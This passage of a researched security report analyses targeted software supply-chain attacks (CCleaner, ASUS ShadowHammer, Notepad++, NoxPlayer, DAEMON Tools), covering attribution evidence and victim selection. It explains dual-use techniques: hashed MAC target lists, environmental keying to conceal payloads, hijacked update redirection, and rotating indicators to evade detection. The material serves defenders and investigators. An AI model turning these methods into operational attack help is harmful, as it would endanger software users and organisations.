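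Other clues fitted less well. Most of the operators' connections came from Japanese networks, where Avast believed hacked machines were relaying the traffic. The operators had logged in to the main server 83 times and to the backup server 17 times, rarely on Saturdays and almost never on Sundays, so Avast concluded that the work was someone's day job. If that person started at 8 or 9 a.m., the login times suggested a time zone four or five hours ahead of Greenwich, which covers parts of Russia, the Middle East and Central Asia and is close to India's. Avast added that several people in different time zones could have produced the same pattern.

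iTWire's *Avast admits more errors in CCleaner malware analysis* (2017) reported this as a retraction of the Chinese link. Avast had actually said that the clues pointing to China were easy to forge, and offered the working hours as a different kind of evidence. By March 2018 it was again describing Axiom as the group likely to be responsible.

Some of these clues are stronger than others. A time-zone setting is easy to change, and a country's absence from a target list that kept changing is weak evidence. Working hours are harder to fake over a month, but interpreting them requires a guess about when one person's day began. Shared code is the strongest clue because an impostor would have to obtain the older malware and imitate it closely, though hacking groups can share or copy code. ShadowPad seemed to strengthen the case in 2018, when Avast believed it was Axiom's own product, but researchers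 have since seen several Chinese groups use it. The most likely culprit is therefore a group with access to Axiom's tools, not necessarily Axiom itself.

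## ASUS Live Update, 2018: a list of targets inside the malware

Between June and November 2018, attackers used the update servers of ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, to distribute a tampered program that compared each computer's MAC addresses with a built-in list of targets. The CCleaner attackers had kept their list on a server, so researchers could read it only after obtaining the server's files. Kaspersky discovered the ASUS attack in January 2019, named it Operation ShadowHammer and recovered more than 600 target addresses. It could not identify the owners of the targeted machines, and what the attackers sent to those machines is still unknown.

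### A signed update from ASUS's own servers

ASUS Live Update came with most ASUS computers and updated their drivers, applications and firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine). When Kaspersky announced the attack, it reported that the tampered versions came from two official ASUS update servers and carried valid ASUS signatures.

At Piriform, the attackers put their code into CCleaner before the company signed it. At ASUS, they took a finished installer from March 2015, overwrote part of it with their own code without changing its size, and signed the result. Kaspersky traced all the tampered updaters it analysed back to this one file.

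The attackers used two ASUS certificates, apparently because the first expired at the beginning of August 2018. Other ASUS programs that Kaspersky examined were signed with a stricter type of certificate, which requires the signer to meet hardware requirements. Kaspersky therefore thought that the attackers had no access to ASUS's production signing device. They had probably either copied the weaker certificates or used a computer on ASUS's network that had them installed. ASUS had signed at least 3,000 genuine files with the same two certificates, which made the certificates very hard to revoke. A month after Kaspersky's warning, new ASUS software was still signed with one of them.

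Some customers had noticed odd updates long before. In June 2018 a Reddit user posted a screenshot of a "critical update" from ASUS that had no name or version number. Someone in the discussion uploaded a file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, but apparently submitted the genuine updater rather than the update it had fetched. In September another user described a nameless critical update dated March 2015, the same month as the installer the attackers had altered. ASUS's US support account suggested a virus scan, which was unlikely to help because the valid signatures had helped the attack go undetected for so long.

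### How the malware recognised a target

When the tampered updater ran, the malicious code computed an MD5 hash of the MAC address of every network adapter in the computer. A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length (128 bits for MD5) and always gives the same result for the same input. It is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The code compared the adapters' hashes with a table the attackers had built in, so it could identify targets without containing any address in readable form.

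If the code found a match, it contacted the command server, sent the matching hash and requested the next piece of malware, which it would run directly in memory. If it found no match, it contacted no server and only wrote a small file containing three dates, each a week ahead.

This made the attack much harder to detect than the one on NetSarang, which was discovered within weeks because infected machines sent regular reports. Kaspersky found the ASUS attack about seven months after it began. The file of dates shows that the malicious code ran and found no match. It doesn't fully rule out that the machine was a target, since a later update with a different table might have matched.

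But this method was less flexible than the CCleaner operators'. The attackers learned nothing about the machines they passed over, and they had to build, sign and upload a new file to add a target. They evidently did this many times, since Kaspersky found 230 different samples containing 14 different tables. The smallest table had eight entries and the largest 307, and some entries appeared in all 14. Investigators got another version of the target list from each new table, whereas most of the CCleaner operators' edits were lost.

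### How many computers, and how many targets

Kaspersky's telemetry showed that more than 57,000 of its users had installed the tampered updater. The company estimated that the attack may have affected over a million people worldwide. Super Punch's *Hackers Hijacked ASUS Software Updates to Install Backdoors on Thousands of Computers* (2019), an excerpt from the news site Motherboard, attributes a lower estimate of half a million to Kaspersky's researchers.

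Scaling Kaspersky's count of 57,000 up to half a million assumes that about one affected computer in nine ran its software, and scaling it up to a million assumes about one in 18. Kaspersky warned that it could not calculate the total from its own data. According to eWeek, the security company Symantec separately found at least 13,000 computers that had received the tampered updates. If few computers ran both companies' products, the two counts add up to about 70,000, which is the firmest minimum available.

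Six hundred targets among a million computers would be about one in 1,700, but this ratio isn't comparable to the one in 41,000 for CCleaner. The CCleaner figure counts machines that received the second stage, while the ASUS figure counts addresses that the attackers hoped to find. Some of the targeted computers may never have installed the update, and one computer can account for several addresses. The number of addresses could also be too low, since Kaspersky could extract tables only from the samples it had found. Unlike in the CCleaner case, investigators had no record of deliveries to compare with the list.

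### Why the attackers paired some addresses

A MAC address is normally unique, but some on the list were not. VMware's software, which runs one operating system inside another, adds a virtual network adapter to the computer. In a certain version for Windows, this adapter has the same address on every machine. Looking for that address alone would have selected every ASUS customer who used that version, so the attackers paired it with the address of the computer's real Ethernet card. Another address on the list belonged to a Huawei USB modem, and apparently all modems of that model shared it.

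The researcher Didier Stevens published *list-interfaces.xlsm* (2019), a spreadsheet that compares the addresses of a computer's network adapters with a public copy of the target list. It reported a match on one of his laptops, but the matching address was VMware's, so the attackers had not targeted him. A company that checked its computers against single addresses could get the same false alarm on every machine with VMware installed.

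The pairs also suggest how the attackers obtained the addresses. Morphisec thought such specific combinations on one computer pointed to significant earlier reconnaissance. Someone listening on an office network could pick up the address of a computer's Ethernet card, but VMware's virtual adapter normally carries traffic only within the computer. The attackers therefore probably had data from a program that had run on the machine, such as earlier malware or the employer's inventory software.

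### Recovering the addresses from their hashes

The hashes hid the addresses from anyone who only opened the file, but an analyst can recover them by hashing every possible address and checking which results appear in the table. A MAC address has 48 bits, so there are 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) possible addresses.

The analyst can shorten the search by using public lists of manufacturer prefixes, which make up the first 24 bits of an adapter's address. Each prefix leaves 24 bits unknown, so the analyst has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, addresses to guess. A manufacturer may have many prefixes, but even 1,300 of them require only about 22 billion guesses, and the analyst can compare each guess with the whole table at once.

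Kaspersky recovered all the 600-odd addresses. When it announced the attack, it released a program and a website that let people check their computers, but it did not publish the list. The security company Skylight Cyber considered this inefficient, because an organization with thousands of computers would rather compare its whole inventory with a list. Skylight decided to extract the addresses from Kaspersky's program, which worked offline and so had to contain them in some form.

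Skylight Cyber's *Unleash The Hash* (2019) describes how the company's researchers did this. They expected to find the malware's MD5 hashes, but Kaspersky had used SHA-256, a stronger function, and had made each guess take more computation. Its program joined a fixed four-byte value to the MAC address, repeated the combination 10,000 times and hashed the result. To check that they had understood the program, the researchers applied the same steps to an address already recovered from the malware and found the resulting hash in Kaspersky's list.

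Skylight's own hardware would have taken about three hours per prefix, or 162 days for the roughly 1,300 prefixes that seemed plausible. The researchers therefore rented a machine with eight powerful graphics processors from Amazon and tested all the prefixes in less than an hour. They recovered 583 of 619 addresses and supposed that the other 36 belonged to manufacturers they hadn't tried.

The malware's own hashes gave even less protection. Trying all 281 trillion addresses against Kaspersky's hashes would have taken about a year and a half at the speed Skylight reached. Computing the MD5 hash of a six-byte address takes less than a thousandth of the work, so by a rough calculation the same rented machine could have tried them all in under a day. Anyone who had a copy of the malware and recognised the table could therefore recover the target list, even without knowing which manufacturers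 to try.

Skylight was probably right to publish the addresses. The attackers already knew them, and a stranger can learn very little about a device's owner from a MAC address alone.

### Environmental keying and the Gauss payload

The ASUS attackers used hashes only to recognise their targets and kept the second stage on their server. With environmental keying, they could have put an encrypted second stage in every copy of the malware and let each target derive the key from its own data.

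Riordan and Schneier (1998), in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, described the idea for programs that travel across networks and run on other people's machines. One of their examples is an inventor who wants to search a patent database without revealing the invention to the database's operator. Another is a "directed virus", which carries instructions it can decrypt only inside one company's network.

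In one of their constructions, the program's author chooses a value N that the program will find only in the right place, such as the name of a machine inside the company. The author hashes N once to get the encryption key, and hashes that key to get a test value. The program carries the encrypted instructions and the test value, but neither N nor the key. On each machine, it hashes the values it finds there twice. If a result equals the test value, the single hash of the same input is the key. Someone who takes the program apart can see the test value but cannot work back from it to the key.

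The analyst can still guess N, as with the ASUS table. If the ASUS attackers had derived a key from a single MAC address, an analyst would have needed the same 16.8 million guesses per prefix to find it. Environmental keying is therefore weak when the values used to derive the key are easy to guess, even if the key is long.

Riordan and Schneier suggested making the key harder to guess by combining several values that are easy to find inside the target's network but not outside it. For example, the key might depend on the names of three machines. A program inside a network of 1,000 machines would have to try at most a billion ordered combinations. An outsider with a list of 100 million machine names would have to try up to 10²⁴.

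Pairing addresses made the ASUS attackers' selection more precise but didn't make the target list any harder to recover. The attackers had hashed the two addresses in each pair separately, so an analyst could recover each one separately too.

Malware authors have used keys of this kind in several ways. Quarkslab, a security company, describes an earlier design, Bradley, with three layers, each of which computes the key to the next. The best-known unsolved case is Gauss, an espionage toolkit. Kaspersky (2012) made it public after recording more than 2,500 infections, most of them in the Middle East.

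One module of Gauss contains an encrypted payload. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains that the module takes several text strings from the computer, tries to decrypt the payload with them and runs it if this succeeds. Kaspersky couldn't break the encryption, so it published what it had and asked cryptographers and mathematicians for help. Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) gives the key length as 128 bits, which allows far too many possibilities to try them all. The only practical approach is to guess the strings, which could be almost anything. A MAC address is easier to guess because it has a fixed length and a public prefix.

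The contents of the Gauss payload were still unknown at the end of 2012. Kaspersky's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012) reports that Jens Steube had released a free tool for attacking its encryption. No solution seems to have appeared since. Steube also wrote the password-guessing program that Skylight later adapted for the ASUS list.

Investigators of the ASUS attack could read the target list but never had the second-stage payload, which was not in the samples. For Gauss, they have had the encrypted payload since 2012 but don't know what it does or which computers it was meant for. Anyone who guesses the right strings will be able to decrypt the payload in the old copies.

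Attackers can use the first stage to collect the values they need for such a key. Related malware that Kaspersky found in video games from Asian companies reported the serial number of each computer's main drive. Kaspersky pointed out that the attackers could later use that number to build a backdoor that would run only on that computer.

### What investigators still do not know

From the recovered MAC addresses, Kaspersky could identify the makers of the targeted network adapters but not their users, because no public register links a MAC address to a person or an employer. Kaspersky found that the addresses were unevenly distributed among manufacturers and that at least one target used VMware, which is common among software engineers, but this is weak evidence of who the targets were. Malpedia's *shadowhammer*, an index of published research on the malware, lists an April 2019 blog post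 about the possible targets, with "Low Confidence" in its title.

ASUS may know more about who the targets were, since it could have identified some of the owners from its sales and registration records, at least where the targeted adapter was built into an ASUS laptop. Kaspersky gave the company the list on 8 March 2019, and ASUS later said that its customer service was contacting affected users.

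Kaspersky also did not know where the attackers had collected the addresses. If the same group carried out the CCleaner attack, they could have come from that attack, which collected the MAC addresses and network domains of more than a million and a half computers. Investigators who have the CCleaner database could test this by looking for the ASUS targets in it.

The second stage is the largest gap in what is known about the attack. Within days of discovering the attack, Kaspersky confirmed that it was no longer active, and could describe only the kind of reply the malware expected from the command server. The attackers had used a newer version of ShadowPad inside the network of another company compromised in the same wave of attacks, so it is reasonable to guess that they also used it on the ASUS targets. But at that company they were trying to control a software developer's network, and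 they may have wanted something else from individual laptop owners.

### Did the CCleaner attack open the way into ASUS?

Two of the 40 computers that received CCleaner's second stage belonged to ASUS. Less than a year later, attackers were distributing malware from ASUS's update servers. HUP's *Hijacked ASUS Software Updates*, a repost of part of Motherboard's article, quotes Kaspersky's Costin Raiu as saying that the CCleaner attack was one possible way into ASUS's network. The attackers could then have stayed there until they were able to use the update system.

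The timing is consistent with the attackers having entered ASUS through the CCleaner second stage. That stage reached ASUS in August or September 2017, and the tampered updates began in June 2018. At Piriform, the same attackers had taken five months to get from their first login to a tampered release. Avast had also warned that they seemed to be looking for companies through which they could attack others.

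Kaspersky attributes both attacks to the same group through several links. The code in the ASUS updaters resembled the code in the tampered video games, including an unusual method of looking up Windows functions. The companies compromised in that wave had the newer version of ShadowPad on their networks. One of the servers this version contacted was in a South Korean university's address range, which Avast had already connected with the CCleaner attackers. Each link is plausible, but the university address comes from the investigation of the other companies, and the malware in the ASUS updaters contacted a different server.

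Even if the same group was responsible, that does not show how it got into ASUS. A group that wanted access to ASUS in 2017 would probably still have wanted it in 2018, and it could have tried again with a stolen password or a malicious email after Avast took down the CCleaner server. That interest would explain both the two infected computers and the later attack, even if the infections did not lead to the attack.

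Common authorship is therefore fairly well supported, but the route through CCleaner is plausible and unproven. To confirm it, investigators would need evidence from inside ASUS, such as signs that the attackers had moved from one of the two infected computers towards the update servers or the signing certificates. ASUS provided none when it responded to the news. CRN's *Asus Response To 'ShadowHammer' Hack* criticized the company for not explaining why the attack had succeeded.

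### ASUS's account and the 2025 vulnerability record

According to Motherboard, ASUS at first denied to Kaspersky that anyone had compromised its server or that the malware had come from its network. The day after their first meeting, ASUS gave Kaspersky an archive of its 2018 Live Update tools, none of which was infected. The denial could have been an honest mistake, because the attackers had altered an old installer and a company that checked only its recent releases would have found nothing wrong.

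On 26 March, the day after the attack became public, ASUS (2019) acknowledged a "sophisticated attack on our Live Update servers". It said the attackers had implanted malicious code in a small number of devices while trying to reach a very small group of users. ASUS also said it had fixed the problem in version 3.6.8, which added checks on updates and stronger encryption, and it offered a tool for checking computers. A version of the statement dated 27 March added that such attacks usually come from a couple of countries and target organisations rather than consumers.

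ASUS's phrase "a small number" is hard to reconcile with the 57,000 installations Kaspersky had counted among its own users. It makes sense only if ASUS was counting just the computers the attackers had selected, rather than all those that ran the first stage.

On 17 December 2025, ASUS filed an entry for the attack in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and CISA added the vulnerability to its list of those that attackers are known to have exploited. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59374* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59374* (2026) gives 7 January 2026 as the deadline for US federal agencies to apply the vendor's fixes or stop using the product.

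Arghire, in *CISA Warns of Exploited Flaw in Asus Update Tool*, explains that CISA's warning refers to the 2018 attack. The Hacker News (2025) reported that CISA had cited evidence of active exploitation, which could suggest that the attackers were back. The listing was still useful because ASUS was ending support for Live Update and old copies could remain on computers for years. The vulnerability record lists October 2021 as the end of support, but ASUS announced in December 2025 that support had ended that month.

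ASUS states in the record that the attack affected only devices that had installed a compromised version and met "specific targeting conditions". That definition excludes the hundreds of thousands of other computers that probably ran the attackers' code. The attackers could have targeted any of those computers by adding its address to the table in the next update.

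## Notepad++, 2025: a malicious update sent only to chosen users

The ASUS attackers sent their code to everyone who installed the update, so investigators had hundreds of samples and a target list. In 2025 another group attacked users of Notepad++, a free text editor for Windows, and chose its victims before sending them anything. As far as anyone knows, all other users received the genuine program. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) describes malicious updates aimed at about a dozen machines, but nobody has published a target list.

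Like NetSarang's tools, Notepad++ is a good product to attack because of who uses it. *国家支援型の脅威アクターがNotepad++のサプライチェーンを悪用* (2026), a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that system administrators and network engineers rely on it. They use it to change server settings, read large log files and check code on jump servers, the guarded machines through which administrators reach the rest of a network.

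### How the updater found its download

A small separate program called WinGUp updates Notepad++. It sends a request to a script on the Notepad++ website, which returns a short XML file containing the new version's download address. WinGUp then downloads the installer from that address and runs it.

Attackers who controlled the update server's XML response could leave the genuine installer alone and change only the download address, and they could do this for selected visitors. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because encryption stops someone on the route from altering the response but not someone who controls the server that writes it.

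A proper check of who made the file could still have stopped the updater from running the substitute. In a release note of 9 December 2025, the developer acknowledged a weakness in how the updater, WinGUp, checked a download's integrity and authenticity. Anyone who could intercept WinGUp's traffic could make it download and run a different program.

The genuine downloads were signed, but Privacy Guides' *Notepad++ Subject to Supply Chain Attack for Months* (2026) quotes security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who points out that some earlier versions relied on a self-signed root certificate, which no outside certification authority had confirmed. Unlike the attackers of Piriform and ASUS, this group apparently didn't need to get its code signed.

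### Losing the server but keeping the credentials

Notepad++'s website ran on a server that the web-hosting company Hostinger shared among several customers. On 2 February 2026 Don Ho, who maintains the program, published a statement on the attack that quoted the hosting company's findings at length. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), a notice from the response team of France's academic network, reproduces the statement. The table compares the attackers' access, as Ho and the hosting company describe it, with the malicious updates that Kaspersky saw.

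| Period in 2025 | Attackers' access | Malicious updates seen by Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|
| June to mid-July | Hosting server | None |
| Late July and early August | Hosting server | First infection chain |
| Mid-August to 2 September | Hosting server | None |
| Early September | Stolen credentials only | None |
| Mid- and late September | Stolen credentials only | Second chain |
| October | Stolen credentials only | Third chain, then second and third |
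| November to 2 December | Stolen credentials only | None |

The attackers lost access to the server on 2 September, when the hosting company happened to update the kernel (the core of the operating system) and firmware during scheduled maintenance. The company's logs show no sign of them on the server after that. However, they still had credentials for the company's internal services until the company changed them on 2 December.

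The hosting company said only that these credentials "could have" let the attackers redirect update requests. They probably did, because five of the seven malicious installers Kaspersky describes appeared after the maintenance, when the attackers had no other known way to redirect the requests. An organisation that cleaned the server and closed the incident in September would have missed most of the attack.

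Estimates of when the attack ended differ because they measure different things. Kaspersky saw no malicious updates from November onwards, and the security experts who worked with Ho concluded that the attack stopped on 10 November. The hosting company gives 2 December, when the attackers lost the ability to redirect anyone. The attackers seem to have wanted to continue, since the company's logs show that they tried again to exploit one of its vulnerabilities after the company had fixed it.

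Ho dated the start of the compromise to June, but Kaspersky first saw a malicious update in late July. The attackers may have spent the first weeks preparing, or their earliest victims may not have run Kaspersky's products.

### Three infection chains in four months

Kaspersky found three infection chains in this attack. An infection chain is the series of programs that takes attackers from the first malicious file to control of a machine. Each of the three began with a malicious installer that arrived in place of the Notepad++ update.

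1. In late July and early August, the installer uploaded the user's name and a list of running programs to a public file-sharing site, and told the attackers' server where to find them. It then installed a genuine copy of ProShow, a program for making slideshows, with a flaw known since the early 2010s. The attackers used the flaw to run a downloader, which fetched Cobalt Strike Beacon, the remote-control part of a commercial tool for testing network security that many intruders also use.

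2. In mid-September, a much smaller installer collected more information, including the machine's network connections. It ran the downloader through a genuine interpreter for the programming language Lua, and the downloader again fetched Beacon.

3. In early October, the installer sent no information at all. It contained a renamed component of Bitdefender's security software and a malicious library with the name of one that the component normally loads. Once loaded, the library decrypted a backdoor that researchers had not seen before.

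*The Chrysalis Backdoor* (2026), by Rapid7, the security company that named the backdoor, reports that Chrysalis let its operators open a remote command line, copy files to and from the infected computer, and make the backdoor delete itself. It contacted a web address formatted like those of DeepSeek's AI chat service, presumably to make its traffic look ordinary. The command server was already offline when Rapid7 began its analysis, so the researchers could not observe what it sent.

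In mid-October the attackers went back to the Lua chain, and later that month they used both it and the Chrysalis chain.

Unlike CCleaner's first stage, the Notepad++ installers did not wait for a server to evaluate the machine's profile. In the first two chains they reported the profile and went straight on to the next malware, and in the third they didn't report one. The attackers had already chosen the victim, so they probably collected the profile to help them once they were inside. MalwareTips' *Notepad++ updater installed malware* quotes a post in which Beaumont says victims reported that the intruders had explored their systems by hand.

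### What the rotation did to shared indicators

After finding an intruder, investigators often share indicators of compromise, such as the fingerprints of malicious files and the addresses of the attackers' servers, so that others can search their own machines for them. In a mass infection like CCleaner's, one file fingerprint could help more than a million people.

The Notepad++ attackers sent seven different installers to the roughly one dozen targeted machines Kaspersky knew about, an average of fewer than two machines per file. Customers of other security companies may have received the same files. The attackers also moved the malicious download to a new server in early October and again in the middle of the month. Even a complete set of indicators from a victim in August would have been little help to someone attacked in October.

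The same problem affected the first searches after the disclosure. The indicators Rapid7 published on the day of Ho's statement covered only the third of three infection chains. Kaspersky then published details of the other two, which it called "unnoticed". An organisation that had searched only for Rapid7's files and addresses could have found nothing even if an administrator's machine had a Beacon from August.

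Some features changed less from chain to chain. All three chains used installers built with the same free tool, and the first two used the same file-sharing site, which company computers seldom contact. Kaspersky recommended searching for these broader signs as well as for particular files. The broader signs remain useful for longer, but searching for the installer tool also produces false alarms because many legitimate programs use it.

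A few people noticed parts of the attack while it was under way. In late September, someone in Taiwan submitted the malicious download address to VirusTotal, two months after the attackers had started using it. A user called soft-parsley described the installer's behaviour on the Notepad++ forum. Kaspersky says its products blocked the attacks it recorded as they happened. But the developer first warned the public in December, after security experts had reported the redirected traffic to him. Blocked files in Manila and San Salvador look like unrelated incidents until someone notices that the same updater started both.

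### The victims and how the attackers may have chosen them

Kaspersky's dozen or so machines belonged to:

- individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia
- a government organisation in the Philippines
- a financial organisation in El Salvador
- an IT service provider in Vietnam

Goodin (2026) reports in *Notepad++ users take note* that three organisations told Beaumont about security incidents on machines with Notepad++ installed. Beaumont said the victims he had spoken to were organisations with interests in East Asia, and he described the activity as very targeted.

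On 11 February 2026, Unit 42 reported further infrastructure connected with the attack and signs of victims in South America, the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The apparent victims worked in cloud hosting, energy, finance, government, manufacturing and software development. Help Net Security's *Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) notes that earlier reports had placed the targets only in Southeast Asia and South America. Unit 42 relied largely on network traffic that matched the known attacks, and did not say how many victims there were.

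These counts can't be added up because nobody has said whether they overlap, so the best-supported minimum is about a dozen machines. The investigators also haven't published how many Notepad++ users requested an update in those months, so a selection rate can't be calculated to compare with CCleaner's.

The attackers clearly chose to target Notepad++. The hosting company found that they had searched its server specifically for the Notepad++ domain, and it saw no sign that they had targeted any other customer there. The evidence that they also chose individual users is good, but mostly indirect. If they had redirected everyone for four months, Kaspersky would have recorded far more than a dozen attacks on users of such a popular program. Redirecting a few requests at random would also have kept the number low, but it would be unlikely to produce Kaspersky's list, on which El Salvador appears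 twice despite having fewer than one in a thousand of the world's people.

We can only guess how the attackers recognised the users they wanted. The obvious method is to compare the IP address of each request with a list, which would work well for a government office or a company with fixed addresses. It explains the targeting of individuals less easily, because home IP addresses often change and seldom reveal who is using them. The attackers might have learned these people's current addresses from an earlier intrusion, or might have selected whole regions or internet providers. The "individuals" Kaspersky described could also have been working from home for an organisation of interest.

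The attackers' motive for choosing these victims is also unclear. Beaumont's description suggests political or commercial espionage in East Asia, but it is based on a handful of conversations. The IT provider, the cloud hosts and the software developers, like the telecommunications companies in the CCleaner attack, could have given the attackers a way to reach their customers. But many people at such businesses use Notepad++, so they might appear among the victims even if the attackers weren't trying to reach their customers.

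The best evidence would be the rule for choosing which requests to redirect. It was presumably on the hosting company's systems or the attackers' own servers, but no one has published a copy. In his February statement, Ho wrote that the exact mechanism was still under investigation. The victims' machines can't show what the rule was. Rapid7 confirmed that the editor and then its updater had run before the malicious installer on the machine it examined, but it found nothing definite to show how the attackers had abused the updater.

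### The case for Lotus Blossom

Ho wrote that several independent researchers thought the attackers were probably a Chinese state-sponsored group, and that this would explain the highly selective targeting. But selectivity alone is weak evidence of state sponsorship, since criminals can also pick their victims.

Rapid7 attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Lotus Blossom, a group that has spied mainly on organisations in Southeast Asia since 2009. Rapid7 based this mainly on the third infection chain, which used a renamed Bitdefender component to load a malicious library. The security company Symantec had earlier described Lotus Blossom using the same component to load a malicious library of the same name. Rapid7 also found that a Beacon from the infected machine shared a public key with a Beacon from another malicious program in a public malware collection.

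The shared key connects the two pieces of malware, but doesn't connect either to Lotus Blossom. The link to the group therefore depends mostly on the Bitdefender technique, which anyone could have copied after Symantec published it. Rapid7 found that whoever wrote one of the related programs had apparently copied a demonstration published by other researchers almost unchanged.

Kaspersky was more cautious, saying only that Chinese-speaking groups commonly use chains like the third one. But it did strengthen the connection among the three chains, because the Beacon that Rapid7 had found resembled those in the first two and used the same word to scramble its settings. If Lotus Blossom was behind Chrysalis, it was probably behind the earlier updates too.

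Later reports often attribute the attack to Lotus Blossom without adding evidence. Unit 42 links to Rapid7's analysis for the attribution, and WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government, repeats it from a published article. Neither report is independent confirmation.

The victims' locations give some further support for attributing the attack to Lotus Blossom. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* lists Vietnam and the Philippines among the group's usual targets, and both are on Kaspersky's list. It also describes a recent expansion into Central America and Oceania, which would account for El Salvador and Australia. But it counts the Notepad++ attack as part of that expansion, so using the expansion to attribute the attack would be partly circular. A Chinese-speaking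 espionage group is most likely the culprit, and Lotus Blossom is the best-supported candidate.

### What the updater checks now

From version 8.8.7, Notepad++ signed its installers with a certificate from GlobalSign, a certificate authority. In version 8.8.9, released on 9 December 2025, its updater, WinGUp, began verifying the certificate and signature of every installer it downloaded, and stopping if either check failed. An attacker who controls only the website can still direct a user's updater to a malicious installer, but the updater will not run it.

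The developer also began signing the XML response, and in February planned to make the updater require a valid signature on it from version 8.9.2. The installer check alone would accept any genuine signed installer, so attackers could in principle direct a chosen user to an old version with a known flaw.

Ho advised users to download version 8.9.1 and install it manually. This was sensible, because updating automatically from an old version would have relied on the weak updater once more. But a new version of Notepad++ was not enough for the people the attackers had chosen, because Chrysalis installs itself as a separate Windows service or startup entry and would have remained after the update. Privacy Guides noted that the project had given users no indicators to check whether they were affected.

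Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About Notepad++ Supply Chain Compromise* reports that the incident was added to the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2025-15556 in early February.

The repaired updater would probably have stopped this attack. It would not stop an attacker who stole the signing key or tampered with the program before signing, as in the earlier cases, and then sent the malicious update to only one user. To detect such an attack, users would need a way to check that everyone is offered the same files, such as binary transparency, which records released software in a public log.

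### BigNox, 2021: the same method against gamers

Attackers had used much the same method more than four years earlier. BigNox makes NoxPlayer, an Android emulator for playing mobile games on a computer. Security Affairs' *Operation NightScout* (2021) reports that BigNox claimed over 150 million users in more than 150 countries, and that the Slovak security company ESET discovered an attack on BigNox's update process on 25 January 2021.

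According to a news report quoted by Schneier in *NoxPlayer Android Emulator Supply-Chain Attack*, the attackers compromised two BigNox servers, one that told NoxPlayer where to find updates and one that stored files. They changed the download address on the first so that it led to malware. They had had access to BigNox's servers since at least September 2020 but used it only against specific machines.

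ESET identified five victims, in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Sri Lanka, among more than 100,000 of its customers who had NoxPlayer installed, which is fewer than one in 20,000. Some of those customers may not have requested an update during the attack, so the rate among those who did could be higher. Applying the one-in-20,000 rate to all 150 million claimed users would give as many as 7,500 victims, but scaling up from a few chosen victims is unreliable, as it was with Avast's early estimate for CCleaner.

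ESET (2021) found no connections among the five victims. Other attackers had sent malicious updates to large numbers of users in the gaming industry in 2019, but ESET saw no sign of that here, so it judged the operation highly targeted. Since the malware could spy on its victims, ESET supposed that the attackers wanted intelligence on people involved in gaming. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't explain why they chose these five, because everyone who uses NoxPlayer is likely to be interested in games.

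ESET did not attribute the attack to a named group. Some of the malware resembled malware found earlier at the Myanmar president's office, whose website attackers had used for a supply-chain compromise in 2018, and at a Hong Kong university in 2020. These similarities suggest that the attackers, or others with the same tools, had political interests beyond gaming. The attackers might have known of the five people from other operations and used NoxPlayer only because those people had it installed.

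## DAEMON Tools, 2026: profiling thousands of machines, then choosing about a dozen

In April 2026, the group that tampered with DAEMON Tools Lite sent malicious code to everyone who downloaded the new version, profiled most of the infected machines, and then tried to install a backdoor on about a dozen. The attackers who used Notepad++ and NoxPlayer, by contrast, chose their victims before sending them anything malicious. Many gamers, developers and IT staff use DAEMON Tools Lite, which opens disk images (files that hold the contents of a CD or other disk) as if they were drives. Kaspersky (2026) discovered the attack in early May, while it was still going on.

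### Eight tampered builds with valid signatures

From 8 April, the official DAEMON Tools website offered Windows installers that contained malicious code and carried the valid signature of the developer, the Latvian company AVB Disc Soft. Kaspersky lists eight tampered builds. The attackers apparently either kept access to the company's systems for about four weeks or set up something that altered each new build automatically.

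DAEMON Tools said on its blog that someone had interfered with its infrastructure, affecting installers in its build environment. That would explain the valid signatures, as at Piriform. A vulnerability record for the attack, reproduced in GCVE (2026), is less definite, citing "build or distribution infrastructure". The company's account is simpler, because attackers who controlled only the distribution servers would also have needed a way to sign their files.

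According to a Kaspersky press release (2026), the company's researchers noticed the attack while studying telemetry. Kaspersky researcher Georgy Kucherin told The Hacker News (2026) that it had gone unnoticed for about a month because people trust signed software from an official website. He also took the delay as a sign of a sophisticated attacker, but that trust alone could explain most of the delay, and the attackers made some elementary mistakes.

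### From a computer's name to a remote-access tool

The attackers had altered three components of DAEMON Tools Lite that run when the computer starts. Each time one of them ran, the first stage sent the computer's full name to a command server, which could reply with a command to download and run another program. The server's address closely resembled the vendor's and had been registered on 27 March, 12 days before the first tampered release.

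On most of the affected machines, that program was an information collector, which sent back much the same profile that CCleaner's first stage had gathered by itself. Moving this task to a separate download let the DAEMON Tools attackers keep the code in the signed installer small and change what they collected without waiting for a new release. But thousands of machines then had to download and run an unfamiliar program, which gave security products more to detect.

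Kaspersky recorded several thousand infection attempts in more than 100 countries. Most of the victims were in Russia, Brazil, Turkey, Spain, Germany, France, Italy and China, and about 10% of the affected systems belonged to businesses and other organisations.

The second stage was a small backdoor that could download files, run commands and execute code in memory. Kaspersky saw the attackers try to deliver it to about a dozen machines belonging to government, scientific, manufacturing and retail organisations in Russia, Belarus and Thailand.

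At one educational institution in Russia, the attackers used the small backdoor to install a fuller remote-access tool, which Kaspersky named QUIC RAT. It could communicate with the attackers over seven network protocols, so blocking one or two would not necessarily have cut it off. It could also inject code into two ordinary Windows processes. Sending the small backdoor first let the attackers inspect a machine before exposing their better tool on it. They may have planned to install QUIC RAT on more of the dozen machines but not done so before the attack became public.

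### How selective the attackers were

If "several thousand" means between 3,000 and 9,000 machines, the attackers chose between one in 250 and one in 750. That is much higher than the one in 41,000 for CCleaner, but the CCleaner figure comes from the attackers' own records, whereas Kaspersky's figures cover only its customers and count attempts, some of which may have involved the same machine.

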